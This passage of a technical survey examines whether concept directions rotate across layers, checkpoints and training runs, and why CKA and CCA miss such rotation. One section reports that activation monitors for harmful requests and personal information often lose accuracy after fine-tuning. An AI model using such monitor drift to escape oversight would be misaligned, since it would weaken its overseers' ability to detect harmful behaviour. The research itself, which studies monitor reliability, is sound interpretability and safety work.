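Linear CKA corresponds to a = 0 and the mean squared canonical correlation to b = 0, while in ordinary ridge regression both are nonzero. Suppose a concept has a variance of only 0.01 along its direction. A linear readout needs weights of length 10 to turn it into an output with variance 1. CKA penalizes weights this large, so the concept counts for little, while under CCA's penalty it counts as much as any other. Kornblith and colleagues' argument about training rests on the same distinction, since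 gradient descent is also slow to learn from directions with little variance.

If linear CKA is exactly 1, the two layers' readouts agree for every target, up to a constant factor. If it is below 1, the readouts can disagree for individual targets.

None of this carries over to a fixed reader. A transferred probe is one example. A steering vector, which a researcher adds to the activations to push a model towards a concept, is another. Suppose someone adds an old steering vector v to the rotated model's stream. Because

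xQ + v = (x + vQᵀ)Q

this has the same effect as adding vQᵀ to the original model. For a random Q in 4,096 dimensions, vQᵀ is almost perpendicular to v, so the model receives a push of the right strength in an arbitrary direction.

The network's later layers also have fixed weights while it processes a text. Raghu and colleagues' argument assumes these layers can adjust, which is reasonable when comparing networks that each learned their own later weights, but not when asking what happens if a concept rotates within one trained network.

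### When "the same direction" has a meaning

A fixed reader can only work if the two layers use the same coordinates. Whether they do depends on how the layers are related, and can't be determined from CKA or CCA.

Layers that share a residual stream have common coordinates, because any rotation has to apply to all of them. In a network without skip connections, each layer has its own coordinates, so a cosine between directions from two layers has no clear meaning, even if the layers have the same width.

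Checkpoints of one training run also share coordinates, because each update starts from the existing weights. Jointly rotating a model's weights leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component along such a rotation. A small step of plain gradient descent therefore does not rotate the residual stream as a whole, though Adam could introduce some drift because it scales each parameter's update separately. A concept can still change direction within these coordinates, and the cosine between its directions at two checkpoints then measures a real change.

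Two runs that split after some shared training may also keep common coordinates. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier work on networks that start from the same weights and see the training examples in a different order only after a certain point. The loss stays low along the straight line between the two networks' weights. If their coordinates differed by a large rotation, a network with the average of their weights would probably perform badly.

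Separately initialized networks normally do not share coordinates. Theus and colleagues found low-loss straight paths between independently trained GPT-2 models only after aligning them. The alignment used a single rotation for the residual stream and separate rearrangements for the neurons and attention heads. Before alignment, the cosine between two networks' concept directions mostly reflects each network's arbitrary starting coordinates.

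Two copies of a model from the same training run can have different coordinates in their residual streams if someone has since rotated one of them. *QuaRot*, for example, applies such a rotation, so a probe for the original model would need the same rotation before it could work on the converted copy.

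## Do concept directions rotate between the layers of trained language models?

Concept directions rotate between the layers of trained language models, often by a large angle. In three studies from 2026, directions changed steadily with depth, and those from distant layers usually had little similarity. Many concepts rotate partly together, but some also move relative to one another.

In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Silvère Gangloff follows mathematical concepts such as "group" and "metric space" through four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Another language model wrote 35 to 90 usable texts about each concept. For each concept, Gangloff averages the activations at the last token of each text and subtracts the average over all concepts.

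In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) used nine methods to build directions for risk-taking in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some methods contrast instructions to take risks with instructions to be careful, some contrast descriptions of bold and timid people, and two use the model's own choices in gambling tasks.

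Henry studied 17 concepts, such as sentiment and negation, in 29 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each concept direction is a difference of means over about 250 pairs of sentences.

All three read activations from the residual stream, whose layers share coordinates, so cosines between layers are meaningful.

| Study | Layers compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Gangloff | Adjacent | 0.88 to 0.90 |
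| Gangloff | Four layers apart | 0.58 to 0.79 |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | Two layers apart | About 0.5 (absolute value) |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | Eight layers apart | Near chance (absolute value) |
| Henry | First and last of a depth segment | 0.285 on average (absolute value) |

### How far the directions turn

A cosine of 0.89 corresponds to an angle of 27°. If a vector turned by 27° at every layer, each time in a new direction, its cosine with the original would be 0.63 after four layers and 0.31 after ten. Gangloff's results roughly match this, with the cosine decaying over about 10 to 11 layers. But the drift is uneven. In all four models, the layers form three groups, and directions are more similar within a group than between groups. The first group ends about a quarter of the way through the network and the second at about 70%.

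One of Gangloff's steering experiments suggests how much such angles weaken steering. A direction 30° away from the concept vector kept about 90% of the vector's effect on the model's internal measure of the concept, and the effect halved at 45° to 60°. If the same tolerance applies across layers, a vector from the previous layer would work almost as well as the layer's own, but one from four layers earlier could lose up to half its effect.

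Kocielnik and colleagues found much faster drift. Cosines dropped to about 0.5 after two layers, where Gangloff's rate would give 0.79. After eight layers they were close to the average absolute cosine of two random vectors, which is √(2/(πd)) in d dimensions, or 0.012 when d is 4,096. Three of the four models in Gangloff's study are about the same size as Kocielnik's, so the difference probably has more to do with the texts and how the vectors were constructed than with model size.

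One risk-taking direction was an exception, with a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 even 14 to 16 layers apart. To build it, the researchers told the model to act as a bold or a cautious character and averaged the activations over its responses. The other methods take activations from prompts or fixed texts. Averaging over many generated tokens may explain the stability, but this method also uses different prompts, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference is responsible.

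Henry divides each network into segments separately for each concept. The boundaries are the low points, across layers, of a separation score, which is the distance between the two groups' means divided by the spread within the groups. A concept has an average of 2.21 segments per model. Henry then compares the concept's direction at the first and last layers of each segment.

The mean absolute cosine over the 493 concept-model combinations was 0.285, which corresponds to an angle of 73°. The absolute cosine was below 0.5 for 91.5% of the combinations and below 0.1 for 15.4%. Model averages ranged from 0.103 for GPT-2 to 0.489 for Qwen2.5-3B and showed no consistent trend with model size.

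These numbers depend partly on where the segment boundaries fall. A direction can turn further over a longer segment, and the correlation between a segment's length and its cosine was −0.53. The mean rises to 0.342 if every segment is weighted equally, instead of every combination of concept and model. The largest turn in a single layer hardly depends on segment length, and its cosine averaged 0.62, or about 52°.

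Kocielnik and colleagues, like Henry, use the absolute values of the cosines. Keeping the signs would either lower the average cosine in each study or leave it unchanged.

### What Henry withdrew

The second version of Henry's paper, from August 2026, corrects or withdraws many claims from the first, published in May. The first version gave the mean cosine between the ends of a segment as 0.233. It also stated that a direction settles by the end of its segment and stays stable through the rest of the network.

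Henry compared only the last layer of each segment with the next layer. But 493 of the 1,091 segments end at the network's last layer, so the calculation compares that layer with itself and gives a cosine of exactly 1. Without these segments, the mean cosine is 0.828, a turn of about 34° in a single layer. This is larger than the typical step in Gangloff's study, so the directions have hardly settled by the end of the remaining segments.

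Henry also withdrew the claim that the layer just after a segment is a better place to remove a concept than other layers of similar depth. In a corrected test, removing the concept's direction just after a segment weakened the concept more than removing it at control layers in 263 of 493 cases (53.3%).

### Turning by addition

A transferred probe may or may not lose accuracy when the old and new concept directions have a cosine of 0.89. Suppose a concept's difference of means is (1, 0), and the next layer adds (0, 0.51) to it. The new difference is (1, 0.51), which has a cosine of 0.89 with the old one, but the two groups are still as far apart along the old direction as before. The probe would lose accuracy only if other variation along that direction increased or the probe's offset no longer fitted.

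The layer could instead write something that also cancels part of the old vector, leaving (0.89, 0.46). The cosine is again 0.89, but the gap along the old direction has shrunk by 11%. After ten steps of either kind, each in a new direction, the cosine is 0.31. With the first kind, the old gap is intact and the vector is 3.2 times its original length. With the second, the length is unchanged and 31% of the gap is left.

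Cosines ignore length, so they cannot distinguish these cases. Kocielnik and colleagues note that the unscaled lengths of their directions differ by a factor of more than 100 across layers. Some of the rotation in these studies could therefore come from layers adding to a concept's vector without erasing what was there.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used trained steering vectors instead of differences of means. They trained a separate vector at each layer of two language models to improve mathematical reasoning. When they added an early layer's vector, the resulting changes in later layers' activations soon became almost perpendicular to the vectors trained for those layers.

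This is weak evidence for rotation, because vectors that improve reasoning at different layers may not represent the same concept. Sinii and colleagues conclude that their vectors work through different mechanisms at different layers.

### Do all concepts turn together?

Suppose three concepts lie in a plane at angles of 0°, 40° and 90°. If the next layer rotates all of them by 30°, each concept's new direction has a cosine of 0.87 with its old one, and the angles between the concepts stay the same. If only the third concept rotates by 30°, its cosine is again 0.87, but its angles with the other two change. The cosine between a concept's old and new directions therefore cannot show whether the other concepts rotated with it.

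In the first of three tests, Gangloff built 20 pseudo-concepts, each from 90 texts chosen at random from the whole collection. Their vectors represent no concept, but they drifted at the same rate as the vectors of real concepts. The drift is therefore a general property of the residual stream.

The second test compared the similarities between all concepts at one layer with those at another. The correlation was 0.98 to 0.99. If the cosines between concepts were identical at both layers, a single rotation would carry every concept's direction from one layer to the other, because equal Gram matrices imply a rotation.

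A high correlation is weaker evidence than equal cosines. The correlation would be 1 even if every similarity halved, which no rotation can do. It also depends very little on any one concept. Gangloff's test of how well the vectors separate texts used 136 concepts. With that many, each concept appears in only 135 of the 9,180 pairs. If one concept's similarities to all the others became unrelated to their old values but kept the same spread, the correlation would still be about 0.985.

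For the third test, Gangloff fitted a linear map from one layer to another on 75% of the concepts and used it to predict the directions of the remaining 25%. The map had to preserve lengths and angles within the space that the concept vectors span. The table gives the cosines between the predicted and actual directions, and the cosines if one assumes that the directions are the same in both layers.

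| Distance between layers | With the fitted map | Assuming no movement |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.94 to 0.98 | 0.87 to 0.96 |
| Four layers | 0.79 to 0.91 | 0.58 to 0.79 |

A fitted rotation must be tested on concepts that were not used to fit it. In thousands of dimensions, a rotation can align a hundred vectors almost perfectly as long as the angles between them have not changed, so a close fit does not show that the same rotation applies to other concepts.

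For layers four apart, the map reduces the angle from 38–55° to 25–38°. A shared rotation therefore explains part of the movement. The rest may come from concepts moving relative to one another, from stretching, which a rotation cannot reproduce, or from errors in the map and the vectors.

The choice of baseline also affects how much movement appears to be shared. When Gangloff subtracted a single set of baseline texts instead of the average over all concepts, the concept vectors had an average pairwise cosine of 0.68 to 0.84 because they all contained the same large component. If that component turned, all the concepts would seem to turn together, however their individual parts moved.

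### Why averaging over layers can mislead

Kocielnik and colleagues encountered shared rotation when they compared different risk-taking directions. They took the cosine between two directions at each layer and averaged the cosines over the layers. Averaging each direction over the layers first and then taking a single cosine changed the results by a factor of about eight.

Their explanation is that the two directions rotate together. Comparing them within a layer cancels the rotation, but averaging over layers mixes almost perpendicular vectors and loses the relationship between the two directions.

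Rotation alone does not necessarily cause this. If two directions have a cosine of c at each of nine layers, and any two vectors from different layers are perpendicular, then averaging each direction over the layers reduces their squared lengths and their dot product by the same factor. The cosine between the averages is therefore still c.

The result changes if part of each direction stays fixed while the rest rotates. Averaging over nine layers cuts the squared length of the rotating part to a ninth but leaves the fixed part unchanged. If the fixed part makes up 20% of each direction's squared length, and the two directions have only their rotating parts in common, the cosine between the averages is c/2.6. Sign changes can widen the gap between this cosine and the average over layers, because Kocielnik and colleagues averaged absolute cosines. If two directions agree at one layer and oppose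 each other at the next, both layers raise the average absolute cosine, but their contributions can cancel if one averages the vectors first.

Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the frame rotates but the relations between directions do not. One of their regressions only partly supports this. Directions built from the model's choices stayed almost perpendicular to those that changed its questionnaire answers at every depth, but directions of the same type became more similar with depth. For two of the three groups of directions, the absolute cosine rose by 0.72 and 0.74 per full network depth, or by about 0.36 between a quarter and three quarters of the way through. Most of this rise came in the first half of the network.

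Rotating all the directions together would have preserved these angles, so either some directions moved differently from others or the estimates became less noisy with depth.

### How much of the rotation is noise?

A difference of means from a limited number of texts contains random error, which can look like rotation. Let r be the expected cosine between two independent estimates of the same direction at the same layer. If the errors at two layers are unrelated, then approximately

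measured cosine = true cosine × √(r₁r₂)

Even without any rotation, the measured cosine would be only √(r₁r₂). This is the noise ceiling.

Henry calls r a noise floor and estimated it by splitting each concept's sentence pairs into two halves and computing a direction from each half. In seven models, the cosine between the two directions ranged from 0.966 to 0.975, with a mean of 0.970, far above the cosine of 0.285 between the ends of a segment.

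But the comparison is not quite fair, because Henry measured r at the layer where the concept is easiest to separate, while segments begin and end at low points of separation or at the ends of the network. Henry acknowledges that the direction is noisier at a segment's first layer, and the same is probably true of many last layers. For noise alone to explain the result, r would have to be as low as 0.285 at both ends of the segment. If r were 0.7 at both ends, the true cosine would be 0.41, which is still a large rotation of 66°.

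In an eighth model, Gemma-2-2b, the two halves agreed less closely (cosine 0.760). Henry attributes this to Gemma-2 models spreading each concept over many more dimensions, which makes 250 sentence pairs too few for a stable estimate. The model's cosine between the ends of segments was still above average, at 0.372.

The formula assumes unrelated errors, but the errors are related when a study uses the same texts at every layer. An unusual text that shifts the average at one layer is likely to shift it similarly at the next. Gangloff reports that the reliability of a concept vector in the middle layers, estimated from two halves of the texts, is about 0.70. If that is the cosine between the two halves, independent estimates from the full number of texts would have a cosine of at most about 0.82, because doubling the texts halves the squared error. Gangloff's cosines between adjacent layers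 are higher, at 0.88 to 0.90, which shared errors can explain.

The pseudo-concept vectors consist entirely of sampling error, so they provide a check on whether shared errors inflate the cosine between adjacent layers. Their cosines are also 0.88 to 0.90. Suppose that 82% of a real concept vector's squared length belongs to the concept and 18% to error. The whole vector's cosine between layers is a weighted average of the cosines of these two parts, so if the whole vector and the error both have a cosine of 0.89, the concept's part does too. Shared errors therefore do not seem to change this estimate of the drift.

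The similarity tables and the fitted map have no such check. Gangloff warns that shared errors may have inflated both the correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 and the map's accuracy. Using different texts for the two layers would avoid this, but unrelated errors would then lower the cosines.

### Whole-layer CKA on the same layers

No study seems to have reported both whole-layer CKA and the cosine similarities between concept directions for the same pairs of layers. There is therefore only indirect evidence that CKA can stay high while concepts rotate between the layers of a trained language model.

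Gangloff's correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 is suggestive because, like CKA, it is unaffected by rotation. This invariance is useful when two spaces share no coordinates. For example, *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses CKA to compare the similarities between colours in a language model with those in human perception.

But each row of Gangloff's tables is a concept, averaged over dozens of texts. Whole-layer CKA has one row per input, so it also depends on everything else that differs between inputs, such as sentence structure and the last word. High-variance components affect it most, so it could be well below 0.98 if those components change between layers, or almost 1 if they stay the same.

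*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* comes closest, reporting both CKA and a concept cosine for the same layers of Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, but its CKA also compares concept vectors instead of inputs.

*StructLens* (2026), on language models, and *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), on models that make predictions from tables of data, compute whole-layer CKA and also the cosine between the activations of the same input or token at two layers. Neither subtracts the mean activation first, so a large component common to all inputs can hide the rotation of a concept. For example, suppose an input's activation changes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1), where the 10 is common to all inputs and the 1 represents the concept. The cosine between them is 0.99, although the concept has turned by 90°.

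## Do concept directions rotate between checkpoints and between training runs?

On current evidence, concept directions from separate training runs are about as similar as random vectors. Checkpoints within one run share coordinates, but further training often changes a layer so much that a probe trained on one checkpoint fails on another. A linear map between the two checkpoints can usually restore the probe's performance, and a rotation alone restores part of it.

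The evidence is indirect because none of the studies below reports the cosine between a concept's directions at two checkpoints. Most test whether probes, steering vectors or other fixed readers still work.

### Moving a dictionary of features to another run

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, took sparse autoencoders trained on one network and applied them to another. Such an autoencoder, as noted earlier, writes each activation vector x as a sum of a few learned directions, its features. The encoder calculates how active each feature is, and the decoder adds them up:

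f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Explained variance measures how accurately the decoder rebuilds x. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is only as accurate as always predicting the mean. It is −1 if the reconstruction and x, both measured from the mean, have the same length but are perpendicular.

McCann tested nine copies of Pythia-70m, a language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream, each trained from a different random seed. McCann also tested five copies of a two-layer, 64-dimensional transformer that tracks nested brackets, all with the same frozen input and output weights. To compare two copies of a model, McCann ran the same inputs through both and used orthogonal Procrustes to find the rotation that best mapped the second copy's activations onto the first's.

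| Measurement | Small transformer | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance on another copy | Below 0 at all internal layers | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance after the rotation | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of feature activity | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Correlation of feature activity after the rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Average cosine between best-matching decoder vectors | 0.89 | 0.91 to 0.93 |

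Five more small transformers with no shared weights gave similar results, with explained variance of 0.97 to 0.99 after the rotation.

### What the recovery shows

High explained variance after the rotation does not prove that the networks have the same features. McCann also gave the small transformer's autoencoders Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. Explained variance was 0.94 to 0.98, almost as high as for another copy's rotated activations. The noise contains no information about brackets, so these autoencoders can reconstruct almost any input with that mean and covariance. A rotation could therefore produce most of the recovery just by aligning the two networks' principal components. McCann reports no such noise baseline for Pythia.

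Correlating feature activity is a stricter test because it compares the same feature on the same tokens in both networks. The correlations rise a lot after the rotation but stay far from 1. Even at a correlation of 0.44, a feature's activity in one network accounts for only 19% of its variance in the other. McCann concludes that rotation explains most of the difference between runs, but by this measure much of the difference remains after the rotation.

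McCann fitted each rotation on one batch and does not describe testing it on separate texts, but overfitting is probably a smaller problem than the noise result. The Pythia data consist of 256 sequences of 256 tokens, or 65,536 rows. If the fit used all of them, two unrelated random tables of that size, flattened after the best rotation, would have a cosine of only about 0.08.

### Is the rotation random?

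McCann argues that the fitted rotations look like uniform random draws from all possible rotations. One piece of evidence is the distance between a rotation R and the identity matrix I, which satisfies

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

in d dimensions. The trace of a random rotation is close to zero, so the expected distance for Pythia is √1,024 = 32.00. The average across 56 combinations of network pair and layer was 31.99. But the distance depends only on the trace, so many highly structured matrices have it too. Swapping the coordinates in pairs, for example, gives exactly 32.00.

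McCann therefore also compared the eigenvalues of the fitted rotations with those of random ones, and a statistical test found no difference in how they were spread around the unit circle (p = 1.000). This p-value is hard to interpret because the test assumes independent values, whereas the eigenvalues of a random rotation repel each other and are therefore more evenly spaced than independent values would be. A matrix that cyclically shifts the coordinates by one place also has evenly spaced eigenvalues. McCann rules out such reorderings separately, by showing that even the closest permutation was far from each fitted rotation.

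A random-looking rotation is plausible because separately initialized networks start without common coordinates. But a rotation that looks random isn't evidence of a good fit, since Procrustes also returns a uniformly random rotation for two tables of independent Gaussian noise.

In a post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann asks readers to examine this claim especially closely. The post says the rotation account would be refuted if rotation did not improve explained variance for some pair of models with at least 10 billion parameters. The account would pass this test easily, because aligning the principal components could improve explained variance even if the features differed.

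### Why do the decoders already match?

McCann found decoder cosines above 0.9 before applying any rotation, which is hard to reconcile with random rotations between networks. If a feature's vector in one network were a randomly rotated copy of its vector in another, the cosine between them would have a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.04. Each Pythia autoencoder has 4,096 features, so a vector's best match among unrelated ones would typically have a cosine of about 0.16.

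McCann's explanation is that the decoders align while the encoders read from rotated coordinates. But the decoder's reconstruction must be in the network's own coordinates, so if the features rotate, their decoder vectors should rotate too.

The autoencoders may instead have started from the same random numbers and kept decoder vectors close to their starting values. McCann doesn't say how they were initialized, and 65,536 tokens is little training data for 4,096 features. An autoencoder can still work well with nearly random decoder vectors, because it has eight times as many as the layer has dimensions and its encoder can learn to combine them. In that case, the cosines of 0.9 would result from the shared starting point and would not be evidence about the networks. Training the autoencoders from different random starts would test this.

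### Steering vectors from another run

McCann also ran a more direct test of concept directions, using differences of means as steering vectors. In the small transformer, the vector for nesting depth worked almost as well in other copies, probably because the shared output weights fixed its direction. In Pythia, which has no shared weights, McCann built vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers from 20 sentences per group. When these vectors were added unchanged to another copy, they altered its predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they altered the original network's.

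The Pythia measurements use KL divergence, which measures how much the predictions change but not whether they change towards the concept or away from it. So they don't show that the vectors steer the opposite way, as the post describes, or that the transfer is "inverted", as McCann calls it. Also, a random rotation would give a cosine near 0, not the −1 of an exact reversal.

McCann recommends rotating a steering vector before using it in another network. The post predicts that rotation will improve the results, but the reported experiments apply the vectors unchanged.

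### One run at two points in time

McCann compared only two checkpoints from a single Pythia run, step 3,000 and the final step, 143,000, at one layer, and calls this evidence the most dubious part of the work. Explained variance was 0.91 for an autoencoder on its own checkpoint's activations, but fell to −0.86 when McCann applied one checkpoint's autoencoder to the other's activations. A rotation raised it to 0.73.

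The fitted rotation was 16.81 from the identity, about half the distance between separate runs. By the formula above, its trace is 371. Dividing by 512 gives an average cosine of 0.72 between a direction and its rotated copy, or an angle of about 44°. Almost no random rotation comes this close to the identity, because the trace of a random rotation has a standard deviation of 1. McCann's description of this distance as about half of the space of rotations is therefore inaccurate.

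The distance can also be large when very little has moved. In one run of the small transformer, McCann found a distance of 10.4 at the input embedding between steps 30,000 and 58,000, close to the 11.3 expected for a random rotation in 64 dimensions. But the old autoencoder explained at least 90% of the variance there. The distance is probably large because the embeddings use few dimensions. With nine meaningful tokens and six dimensions for position, the centred activations span at most 14 of the 64 dimensions, and the fit can rotate the other 50 arbitrarily. If those 14 dimensions had not moved at all and the other 50 had rotated at random, the distance would still be about 10.0.

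### Probes that fail during further training

Probes give better evidence of change within a run. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained probes on a model's activations and then continued training the model. Within 1,500 steps, the probes had fallen to near chance in all three runs. They also failed in all six tests on a network from another seed. The models tested were probably the small transformers, with 8 layers and 256 dimensions, that Dingeto used for most experiments with known ground truth. Those transformers learn from template stories about a person, a place and an object.

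Dingeto then ran the same inputs through the old and new models and fitted an affine map (a linear map plus a shift) from about 7,000 pairs of activations, without using concept labels. The map restored the probes' accuracy in all nine cases, so the information was still linearly readable.

For three of the nine cases, Dingeto compared simpler maps. Maps of rank 1 or 4 recovered almost none of the lost accuracy, a pure rotation recovered about half, and non-orthogonal changes of rank 16 to 64 recovered nearly all of it. Two of the three cases compared separate seeds, so the estimate for checkpoints within a single run rests on one example. Accuracy also does not fall in proportion to the angle that a concept turns, so recovering half of the lost accuracy doesn't imply that half of the movement was rotation.

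The results across seeds support rotation less than McCann's do. One reason could be that explained variance depends mostly on the directions with the most variance, while a probe for a person's name may rely on directions with very little variance.

Probes can also fail for reasons other than drift. In another experiment, Dingeto trained Pythia-160M to keep certain words easy for a linear probe to read, then continued training without that objective. Within 250 steps, the probes' AUC dropped from 0.98–0.99 to 0.83–0.85, even though Dingeto refitted them at each checkpoint. (AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) A linear map cannot repair this loss, because much of the information is no longer linearly readable.

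### The same problem in larger models

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found drift in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B after ordinary fine-tuning. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and whether the model should comply with a request or refuse it. Duan counted how often a transferred probe lost at least 0.05 AUC:

| Update to the model | Probes losing at least 0.05 AUC |
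|---|---|
| Storing the weights at lower precision | 1% to 3% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices | 43% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA on a low-precision model | 54% |

In a sample of 42 cases, refitting the probes recovered a median of 98% of the loss. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of the probes for compliance and refusal. Duan suggests that personal information may occupy directions with little variance, which fine-tuning can move more easily. If so, CKA would be least sensitive to changes in the concepts most likely to move.

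Duan also fitted maps between the old and new activations without using labels, and counted all 111 damaged probes that needed repair as repaired. The criterion was lenient because a map only had to recover half of the lost AUC or bring it above 0.70, and many damaged probes were already above 0.70. But the average results were much better than this minimum. For personal information, the maps brought AUC back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the damage. Duan did not test how much a rotation alone would recover.

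### What CKA and CCA would register

Suppose that further training changes a layer from X to XA, where A is an invertible matrix. We can always write A = SQ, where S stretches or shrinks the layer along perpendicular axes and Q is a rotation or reflection. Since CKA ignores Q,

CKA(X, XSQ) = CKA(X, XS)

The rotation in Dingeto's maps is therefore invisible to CKA, and only the stretching can lower the score. CCA ignores the stretching too.

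For example, take a layer with 256 uncorrelated directions of equal variance. If S doubles the length of 32 of them, CKA falls to 0.81. If S halves them instead, CKA is 0.96. CCA is 1 in both cases.

CCA could still have been below 1 in Dingeto's experiments, because a map can restore a probe by recovering only the directions that the probe reads. The rest of the layer could have changed in ways that no linear map can undo, which would lower both CCA and CKA.

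### Similar images, different vectors

*Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (Si and Qin, 2026) reports both kinds of measurement on the same checkpoints of image classifiers. Si and Qin trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 tasks in sequence, each with five new classes of images, and mixed in stored examples from earlier tasks to prevent forgetting. After every task, they recorded the activations for a fixed set of images from the first task.

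The networks still classified the old images well, but each image's activation vector gradually changed. The similarities between images were more stable. In the last three of the network's four stages, CKA between neighbouring checkpoints was 0.87 to 0.97, and it was still about 0.68 to 0.80 after 19 further tasks. In the first stage, CKA was only about 0.64 even between neighbouring checkpoints.

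Si and Qin conclude that much of the drift is consistent with changes that roughly preserve the geometry of the images' activations. They did not fit a rotation, and part of the result could come from a common shift, in which training adds the same vector to every image's activations. Such a shift changes the cosine between an image's old and new vectors but leaves every difference of means the same. It does not affect ordinary CKA, but it can somewhat affect the version in this study, which first scales each image's vector to length 1.

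Drift in the study also seemed to depend on the method used to preserve old knowledge. A method that strongly anchored important weights almost stopped the drift, but the network then learned later tasks poorly. When Si and Qin instead penalized changes to the old images' activations, accuracy stayed high on the first task but fell on new ones.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Chan and colleagues compared language models before and after training for reasoning, using measures with different invariances. In one pair, the training was supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. In another, it was a long period of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They also trained every model to represent a text as one vector, with similar vectors for related texts, which made it an embedding model of the kind used for tasks such as search.

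They fitted a rotation between the models in each pair and scored how close it was to a permutation. The score is based on the entropy of the squared entries in each row, which add up to 1 and so can be treated as probabilities. It is 1 for a permutation, 0 if all entries have equal size, and about 0.10 for a random rotation in 1,536 dimensions, the width of these models. The table also gives the overlap between each token's five nearest neighbours in the two models, calculated as the number of shared neighbours divided by the number in either set.

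| Difference between the models | Permutation score | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.108 | 0.052 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, as embedding models | 0.142 | 0.069 |
| Long reinforcement learning | 0.161 | 0.455 |
| Long reinforcement learning, as embedding models | 0.863 | 0.451 |

The rotation fitted after long reinforcement learning scored 0.161, much closer to the score of a random rotation than to that of a permutation, although Chan and colleagues describe it as nearly a permutation. Six other pairs, which also differed by reinforcement learning, scored between 0.44 and 0.99.

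CKA stayed high after the long reinforcement learning, even though only about three of five nearest neighbours stayed the same (an overlap of 0.455). A rotation cannot change which neighbours are nearest, so the layers must also have changed in other ways that had little effect on CKA. After supervised fine-tuning, CKA dropped and almost all the neighbours changed. Transferred probes for news topics also worked less well than after reinforcement learning.

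Chan and colleagues take the jump from 0.161 to 0.863 as evidence that embedding training brought the two models' coordinates back together, but the coordinates may never have moved far apart. The permutation score gives every row of the rotation equal weight, and if most directions have little variance, noise largely determines how the fit rotates them. Embedding training tends to spread variance more evenly, so it could have made the fit more accurate without undoing any real rotation. Comparing the concepts' differences of means directly, before and after each stage of training, would distinguish the two explanations.

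## How should a concept be followed when its direction may have turned?

The way to follow a concept between two layers or checkpoints is to compute its direction in both and compare the two directly. If they differ, the next step is to fit a map between the layers on other concepts and check whether it also maps this concept's first direction to its second. CKA and CCA cannot replace either step, because both can stay at 1 however the concept's direction changes.

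### Four questions and how to answer them

| Question | Measurement | Changes that cannot affect the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does an old probe or steering vector still work? | Use it unchanged, and take the cosine between the old and new directions | None in general (the cosine ignores length) |
| Is the concept still linearly readable? | Refit a probe and test it on new examples | Any invertible linear map |
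| Has the concept kept its relations to other concepts? | Compare its cosines with the other concepts in both layers | Rotations and isotropic scaling |
| Are the layers alike as wholes? | Linear CKA or CCA | Rotations and isotropic scaling for CKA, any invertible linear map for CCA |

When concepts A and B swap coordinates on the square of four examples, only the first measurement changes. A refitted probe still classifies every example correctly, A and B are still perpendicular, and the CCA and CKA scores are both 1.

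A transferred probe can also still work when the cosine between the old and new concept directions falls, because a layer can turn a concept by adding to its vector without weakening the old part. Someone who needs a working probe should therefore test it directly.

The third question is better answered from one concept's row of the similarity table than from the whole table. If one concept among 136 lost its old relations to the others, the correlation between whole tables would hardly change, but the correlation for that concept's own row of cosines would fall to about zero.

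### Three maps, tested on held-out concepts

Suppose we have directions for many concepts in both layers. Set some concepts aside, and write the old directions of the rest as the rows of a matrix U and their new directions as the rows of V. Then predict where the held-out concepts should be, in three ways:

1. **No map.** Predict that each direction u is unchanged. This only makes sense if the layers share coordinates.
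2. **An orthogonal map.** Find the orthogonal matrix Q that brings UQ closest to V. Orthogonal Procrustes gives it directly: take the singular value decomposition UᵀV = ADBᵀ and set Q = ABᵀ. The prediction is uQ.
3. **A general linear map.** Find the matrix M that minimizes ‖UM − V‖². The prediction is uM.

For each held-out concept, the cosine between the predicted direction and the one measured in the new layer shows how accurate the prediction is. Gangloff's held-out test, described earlier, compared the first two predictions.

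*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) points out that Procrustes needs paired items and layers of equal width. If the widths differ, we can add columns of zeros to the narrower layer or reduce both layers to the same number of principal components.

A map fitted on activations often includes a shift p, so that x becomes xM + p. The shift cancels in a difference of means, so a concept direction θ should become θM, without p. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), which moves steering vectors from small language models to larger ones, gives a formula that adds p to the mapped vector. Unless p is small, this pushes all the mapped vectors towards the direction of p.

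Probe weights need different treatment, because they transform by the inverse of the map. The simplest way to reuse an old probe is to fit a map from the new layer back to the old one and give the probe the mapped activations.

### A worked example

Let the old directions be A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (2, 1). We fit the maps on A and B and hold out C. The last three columns give the cosine between C's predicted and actual new directions.

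| Change | New A | New B | New C | No map | Orthogonal | General linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotation by 90° | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 2) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotation by 90°, with A's axis tripled | (0, 3) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 6) | 0.29 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Rotation by 90°, but C moves to a third coordinate | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | Along the third coordinate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

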